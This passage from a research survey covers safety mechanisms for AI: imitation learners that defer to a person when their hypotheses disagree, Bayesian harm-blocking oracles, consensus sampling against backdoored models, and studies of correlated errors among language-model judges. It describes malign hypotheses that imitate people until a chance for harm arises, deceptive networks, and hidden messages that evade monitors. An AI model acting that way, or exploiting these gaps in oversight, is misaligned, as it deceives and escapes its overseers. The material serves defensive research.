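| 3 | A | B | B | B |
| 4 | A | A | A | B |

In every row, one hypothesis disagrees with the other three, and in the third row that hypothesis is the true one. The learner can't tell in advance in which row this will happen, so it has to ask whenever the hypotheses disagree. The first two questions each eliminate one wrong hypothesis, and the third eliminates the last. With N hypotheses, the learner needs N − 1 questions if the row where only the true hypothesis disagrees comes late.

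If the N hypotheses start with equal weights, the true one has a weight w of 1/N, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano guessed that for a realistic model of a person, w is smaller than 1 divided by 2 to the power of 100 trillion. Ordinary Bayesian prediction scales much better, with the logarithm of 1/w.

Cohen agreed with the conclusion but considered the case unrealistic. Most hypotheses about a person would fail on the first few observations rather than one at a time. If each early observation eliminates half the remaining weight, the true hypothesis's share of the weight grows exponentially. The learner would soon be left with hypotheses that can all predict the person correctly, including some that do so only until a good opportunity to cause harm arises. The outcome then depends on how the weight of these malign hypotheses compares with that of the true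 one.

#### Kosoy's rule

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, sketched a rule that makes this comparison explicit. She assumes there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and that each hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. She also assumes that the malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the true hypothesis has a weight of at least δ. The learner starts by discarding every hypothesis whose weight is below δ.

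Let p₀ be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and p₁ the weight of those that predict 1. The learner outputs 0 if p₀ > p₁ + ε or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1. It outputs 1 in the mirror-image cases, and otherwise asks the person. Here is what it does when ε is 0.01:

| Weight predicting 0 | Weight predicting 1 | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.400 | Outputs 0 |
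| 0.503 | 0.497 | Asks |
| 0.006 | 0.002 | Asks |
| 0.006 | 0 | Outputs 0 |

In the first row, the learner acts even though its hypotheses disagree. Malign hypotheses can account for at most 0.01 of the 0.6, so the harmless ones would have favored 0 without them. Unlike the learner of Cohen and colleagues, this one does not give the true hypothesis a veto. It relies instead on the assumption that following the majority of harmless hypotheses is safe. Kosoy noted elsewhere in the discussion that this assumption can fail, because a sequence of actions may be dangerous even if a harmless hypothesis supports each action.

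The number of questions has two parts. While much weight remains, the learner asks only when the two sides are almost equal, so each answer eliminates about half the weight. Getting from 1 down to ε takes about log₂(1/ε) questions. After that, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more, which takes about ε/δ questions. Ignoring constant factors, the total is

log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

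If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001, that is about 7 + 10 = 17 questions. A learner that asked at every disagreement could need as many as 999, because up to 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 0.001.

Christiano accepted that the sketch resolves the question for people who always act predictably. For people whose choices are partly random, he expected the second part to grow to (ε/δ)², or 100 questions in this example. But he thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which is about 10³⁰. At a billion questions a second, the learner would need about 40 trillion years to ask even 2¹⁰⁰ questions.

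#### How much heavier the malign hypotheses are

The ratio depends on how the learner assigns prior weights. A common choice is to halve a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description, which favors simpler hypotheses. The ratio could then be 2¹⁰⁰ if the shortest malign hypothesis were 100 bits shorter than the true one. Christiano did not find such a gap surprising for models a trillion bits long, since it would be only one ten-billionth of their length.

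Cohen expected the true hypothesis to be simpler than a malign one. A malign hypothesis has to predict what the person would do and also determine when to deviate, so the part that predicts the person's behavior should be simpler on its own. Christiano replied that a part can have a longer description than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. A malign hypothesis might use a compact way to reconstruct the person's behavior that the true hypothesis doesn't.

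Cohen also pointed out that eliminating one malign hypothesis takes only one question, even if its weight is enormous, because a single wrong prediction rules it out. Many questions are needed only if there are many such hypotheses. Christiano answered that there would be many, since anyone could pad a hypothesis that is 100 bits too short with 100 arbitrary bits and get about 2¹⁰⁰ variants. Neither side had a proof, and whether the number of questions is 17 or 10³⁰ depends on this one unknown ratio.

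Asking can itself be dangerous. Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, observed that a malign hypothesis can make the learner ask at any moment by creating a disagreement. For example, a self-driving car might hand over control just as it needs to swerve. Kosoy assumes in her sketch that asking never makes a safe situation unsafe, and she invited readers of her comment to question that assumption.

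### When training produces a single model

Modern training does not produce a weighted list of hypotheses. In the same discussion, Christiano compared searching for a neural network to searching for the single most probable hypothesis. Running all the serious candidates could multiply the compute needed for every answer by about ε/δ.

Evan Hubinger, who coined the term inner alignment, thought most of the danger was that no model in the group would have learned the intended behavior. He argued that developers will prefer gradient descent, which improves one network in small steps, because it takes much less computation than tracking many hypotheses. If gradient descent finds a deceptive network first, the existence of a correct one in the space of possible networks doesn't help. Kosoy suggested training a population of networks from different starting points, or training a second model to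 give the opposite of each prediction and checking how easily it learns to do so. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike. Cohen agreed with another commenter that ensembles of neural networks may have correlated errors, and claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

Demski roughly estimated that if each training run has a 10 percent chance of producing a safe model, about ten runs should be enough to get one, and if the chance is 0.01 percent, about 10,000. These estimates are slightly generous, since ten independent runs at 10 percent would include at least one safe model 65 percent of the time, and it would take 29 to reach 95 percent. But Demski doubts that the runs are independent, and if a training method either works or doesn't, repeating it adds little.

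The maze experiments of Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest how large such a group might have to be. One of their 512 agents learned an unusual preference. If that preference were the intended one and the true rate were one in 512, developers would need to train about 1,530 agents to have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one with it.

Even a good model can be dropped from the group. Suppose an honest but imperfect model of a person mispredicts her taste in music, while several malign models predict it correctly. If music comes up often, the honest model loses weight and drops out, and the remaining models can then agree on a harmful action. Cohen argued that realizability is less demanding for imitation than for predicting the whole world, since the learner can be larger than the person it imitates. Demski replied that an exact copy of a person would still be one of at least 10¹⁰⁰ hypotheses,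 more than a learner can run.

#### One network in place of many hypotheses

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training one network to estimate the probability that the weighted hypotheses together would assign to a statement. If the estimated probability that a planned action will cause harm is too high, the surrounding software blocks the action.

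Their safety theorem bears on the weight of malign hypotheses. To cause a disaster, the network would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that very few networks do this before training, and that training does not favor them because it never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Under these assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous network. But the theorem assumes that dangerous networks are rare, which the paper supports with plausibility arguments, and the paper does not offer a finished design that meets the other requirements. The theorem also measures safety against what the data support, so it excludes harms that the full set of hypotheses would not predict.

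An average can also hide a correct warning. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well, one of which is true. Suppose four of five members put the risk of an action at 1 percent and the fifth puts it at 60 percent. Their average is 12.8 percent, so a system that blocks actions above 20 percent would allow this one, which would be a serious mistake if the fifth member is right. A system that follows the most worried member can't underestimate the risk, provided one member holds the true theory.

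The drawback of this approach is too much caution. In the paper's experiment, the system played a simulated ten-lever slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. When the system took many theories into account, it rejected almost every lever, so it caused few explosions but earned little. When it considered only the most probable theories, the machine often exploded.

This approach can work even when the data can't identify the intended meaning of harm, as long as the system keeps that meaning as a candidate. Suppose one theory defines harm as damage that occurs, and another defines it as damage that someone records. While the records are accurate, both theories fit the observations equally well, so a sufficiently cautious system keeps both. If it then considers an action that would falsify the records, the first theory predicts harm and the system blocks the action.

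### Consensus sampling

A method for language models replaces the search for a true hypothesis with a weaker requirement, that several existing models are safe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start with k models, of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. The algorithm works in rounds:

1. It picks one of the models at random and has that model write an answer.
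2. It calculates the probability with which each of the k models would have written exactly that answer.
3. It divides the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accepts the answer with the resulting probability.
4. If it rejects the answer, it tries again. After R rejections, it gives no answer.

With three models, two of them safe, the rule treats three possible answers as follows:

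| First model | Second model | Third model | Average of two lowest | Average of all | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 100% |
| 4% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

An answer that only one model would give is never released, even if it looks harmless, such as a picture with a hidden message or a long program with a planted security hole. Kalai and colleagues proved that the probability of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models. The proof works for any definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to specify one.

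The guarantee on how often the algorithm answers is more fragile, because it requires most of the models to be safe and the safe models' outputs to overlap. Overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lowest probability any safe model gives that answer. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the algorithm fails to answer at most 0.9^R of the time, where R is the number of rounds. This limit is 35 percent with ten rounds and 4 percent with thirty. But going from ten rounds to thirty also triples the upper limit on the risk of an unsafe answer, from 10 to 30 in a million if each safe model gives an unsafe answer once in a million times.

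Two safe models can give the same advice and still have no overlap. If one always writes "color" and the other "colour", they never produce the same text when the word comes up. The algorithm can't distinguish this harmless quirk from a malicious model's secret signal, so it has to treat both as potentially unsafe. Kalai and colleagues warn that overlap may shrink exponentially as answers get longer. The method is much better suited to yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers, though comparing answers directly is also easiest in these cases.

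In an image test of consensus sampling, one of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one over 30 prompts. It gave no answer for 37 percent of the prompts when limited to one round, and answered all of them when allowed four. However, both safe sources were the same image model, so their output distributions overlapped completely, and the test does not show how well the method works with models from different developers.

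*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that always answers. After R rejections, it returns one of the rejected candidates, chosen to limit the influence of unsafe models. The safety proof still assumes that most of the models are safe. The change also removes a valuable signal for oversight, because a failure to agree would otherwise send the case to a person.

Developers can lower s to 1, which makes the method similar to the imitation learner's veto. The risk is then at most R times that of the safest model, but one malicious model can block every answer. No setting helps when all the models would give the same unsafe answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in several models,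 while some jailbreaks already work on models from many developers.

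## How independent the errors of today's models are

Researchers have measured how much the errors of hundreds of language models overlap, nearly always on benchmark questions with known answers. The overlap is large even between models from different developers. The harm it does depends on whether people use the models to vote on an answer or to choose what to review.

### Similarity rises with capability

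Goel and colleagues measure how similar two models' mistakes are by removing the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each samples one from its own probabilities. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 81.3 percent of questions, and their similarity would be zero. If they agree on 87 percent, their similarity is 0.057/0.187, or about 0.30.

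Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, because mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

All nine models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the study adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from the more capable Llama-3.1-70B.

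*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so when two models are both wrong, they would probably choose the same wrong option more often than chance even if they had nothing in common. On Helm, sharing a developer raised this rate of agreement by only 2 percentage points. The rate was about 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer added 7 points and sharing an architecture added 8, while the same difference in accuracy added 5.

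Models from different developers can also make nearly identical errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, although no public statement links the two.

Newer models mostly fit the trend that more capable models make more correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. On the RewardBench test set, the three were 91 to 93 percent accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five smaller models were 66 percent accurate on average, with an error correlation of 0.20. Errors were about as correlated among capable judges from different developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). But on a second dataset, the Gemini models' errors were hardly more correlated than those of the small models.

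Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the trend. When a label is wrong, two accurate judges will usually both give the right answer and both be scored as wrong. If 3 percent of labels are wrong and each judge errs independently on 5 percent of cases, their measured errors will have a correlation of about 0.33. For judges that err on 35 percent of cases, the correlation would be only 0.01. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10 percent of labels at random and saw little change, but they ran this test on the less accurate judges.

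### How many votes a panel is worth

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. Afrin and Shihab derive it from the variance formula used earlier for ensembles of judges. For J judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 are worth 9/(1 + 8·0.4) = 9/4.2, or about 2.1 independent votes. Three judges with a correlation of 0.2 are worth exactly as much. For a given correlation ρ, adding judges brings the number closer to 1/ρ but never above it, so no panel with a correlation of 0.4 is worth more than 2.5 independent votes.

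In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between pairs of models' errors was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model.

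The number of votes changed little when the prompt was reworded or the models' answers were made more random, and it fell to 1.94 when the models were asked for step-by-step reasoning. Judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families (0.44 against 0.39), and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the number of votes to 1.93.

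Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on this and two similar datasets. But the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so people could rarely all be wrong together. Some of the models' shared errors may also reflect a different idea from people's of what counts as a contradiction. On the pairs that all nine judges missed, about half the errors were calling sentences contradictory when most people did not.

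*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models when they estimated unknown quantities. At that correlation, thirty estimates are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not measurably more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families.

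*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. That figure overstates their shared mistakes, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who correctly give every coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors by this definition.

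### Voting and review

A panel can be worth few votes and still be useful for choosing what to review. Kohli's results show how often the majority was wrong when the nine judges agreed and when they did not:

| Verdicts | Sentence pairs | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All nine judges agreed | 319 | 29 |
| At least one judge differed | 681 | 251 |

A router that flagged every disagreement would have exposed 251 of the majority's 280 errors, or 90 percent. But reviewers would have had to read 68 percent of the pairs, and reading the same number of pairs chosen at random would have exposed about 68 percent of the errors.

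All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but on 22 of these they gave different wrong answers, so a router would have caught them. On the other 29 they all gave the same wrong answer, which means 9.1 percent of the unanimous verdicts were wrong. Kohli calculates that the figure would have been only about 0.02 percent if the judges had been independent. Unanimous verdicts were therefore more likely to be right, but unanimity was much weaker evidence than it would have been from nine independent judges.

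### Pairs of models and model families

Most routers compare two models. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models in five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, logical inference and the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers recorded each model's yes-or-no answer and used two types of probe to read a verdict from its internal activity.

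Average coverage, the share of the more accurate probe's errors that disagreement exposed, was 39 percent with one type of probe and 43 percent with the other. Coverage was much lower for the models' own answers. For a typical pair, it was only 3 percent on the dataset of simple facts, 16 percent on logical inference and 1 percent on film reviews. Many of the models answered yes too readily, and two models that accept nearly every claim cannot expose each other's mistakes.

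After an adjustment for this habit, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 13.3 percent of the time when judged by their answers, compared with 9.1 percent for one type of probe. The probes did better because each was more accurate, even though their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

As noted earlier, pairing models from different families barely changed false agreement. That comparison was partly unfair to mixed pairs because two families had only one model each, both less accurate than average. Without those two models, the false agreement rate on one type of probe was 8.4 percent both within and across families. On the other type, a gain of about one percentage point remained, but it was no longer statistically detectable among models of similar size.

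Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5 to 29 percent, so developers would learn more from testing specific pairs on labeled examples than from checking that the models have different makers.

### Finding shared errors without labels

Most of the errors that a comparison misses are in claims that both models accept. The contradiction check described earlier can prove that some of these errors exist by counting how often both models accept a claim and its opposite.

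In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models judge 100 pairs of opposite claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true claim. Anyone can count these 6 contradictions without knowing which claims are true, which shows that the false-agreement rate is at least 6 percent. The real rate is 10 percent, but the other 4 shared errors produce no contradiction to count.

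The check gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, so a low result doesn't show that the models share few. On one dataset, it certified as little as 5 percent of the shared errors for probes trained on both claims of each pair. The check also assumes that the claims in each pair contradict each other. If both are true, two models that accept both are right, but the check counts an error.

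The check can prove that two models share an error, but it misses most of their other shared errors. To find these, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' internal activity. Given one shared error and one claim that both models had correctly accepted, the detector ranked the error as more suspicious 82 percent of the time. Probes trained only to tell true claims from false ones did better than this specialized detector, reaching 90 percent. Including the second model's activity did not improve the detector.

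The detector needs labeled examples from the task at hand, and its success rate fell to about 65 percent on unfamiliar datasets. A simpler method did better there. It ranks agreements by the confidence of the less certain of the two probes and sends the lowest-ranked ones to review. Of the 10 percent of agreements ranked most doubtful, 23 percent were errors, compared with 10 percent in a random sample. A router could therefore reserve some review time for doubtful agreements as well as disagreements.

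### When every model fails

A larger group would expose more errors if its members rarely all failed together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition math problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. Standard statistical models based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only 2.1 to 2.3 percent.

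Correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails. The table shows two groups of three models, each tested on four problems.

| Problem | Models that fail in group A | Models that fail in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | None |
| 2 | First | First and second |
| 3 | Second | First and third |
| 4 | Third | Second and third |

In both groups, each model fails on two problems and any two models fail together on one, so every correlation is zero. Yet only group A has a problem that every model fails. Chen attributes the math results to some problems being hard for all models at once. This matters more in large groups. The prediction was accurate for two models, but for all 67 the actual rate was about two and a half times the predicted one.

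The estimate rests on only 17 problems, and a fault in the answer key or the automatic grading would also make every model appear to fail. Question format affects how often all the models fail. On 79 graduate-level science questions with answer options, at least one model was always right. When Chen removed the options, no model was right on 10 of the 79. With options, a large group of models will nearly always include one that picks the right answer by chance, which doesn't show that the group can work it out.

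These figures also overstate how many errors a router would miss. Chen counted every problem that all the models got wrong, even when their wrong answers differed. In the polling study described earlier, models that failed the same math problem gave the same wrong answer only about half the time.

### Choosing models that err differently

Developers can find models whose errors are less correlated, but using them often lowers accuracy. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a highly capable judge and a small open one had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six capable ones took the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3 percent on their own.

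The coverage formula shows what the same choice means for review. Suppose a capable judge is 92 percent accurate and a developer must choose a second judge to compare it with. Using the average accuracies and correlations from that experiment gives these results for 1,000 cases, in which the first judge makes 80 errors:

| Second judge | Accuracy | Error correlation | Errors exposed | Cases to review |
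|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another capable model | 92% | 0.56 | 32 | 65 |
| Small open model | 66% | 0.07 | 44 | 348 |

The small model exposes 12 more errors than the capable model, but reviewers have to read more than five times as many cases. The capable model exposes only 40 percent of the errors, but about half of the cases it flags are ones the first judge got wrong.

Selecting models for diversity while holding accuracy constant avoids some of this drawback. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much smaller two models' answers became when compressed together rather than separately, after adjusting for length and the characters used. Models whose answers had less structure in common by this measure also shared fewer wrong answers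 on ten unrelated benchmarks. Differences in the meaning of their answers did not predict how many wrong answers they shared.

Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen by this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar accuracy. The measure needs no labels, so developers could use it to shortlist models for tasks without an answer key.

Software experiments also suggest that majority voting has a limited benefit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites one in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131.

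In another experiment described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), combining different models made software more reliable, but the gain was less than half of what it would have been if the models' errors had been independent.

### Benchmark errors and unintended goals

Nearly all these measurements concern facts, reasoning and answer quality, so they don't show whether models from different developers would acquire the same unintended goal. Two models could miss the same exam questions because both learned from the same textbooks, yet behave differently when given a chance to deceive someone. They could also make unrelated factual errors but share a tendency to flatter users, if raters rewarded flattery in both.

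The measurement most closely related to human values comes from the second dataset that Hossain and colleagues used, which contains human preferences collected to train safer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 matched the human choice 71 percent of the time on average, and their departures from it had a correlation of 0.60. By the coverage formula, comparing two such judges would expose only about 28 percent of one judge's departures. But a departure is not always a mistake, since the people who made the choices may have been biased.

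The benchmarks also don't show whether severe errors are more likely to be shared. Gorbett and colleagues tested models on fixed claims, and they note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text another has written. The experiments that compared unintended behavior directly, such as those with maze agents and with math questions whose answer was always option A, used small agents or deliberately flawed training data.
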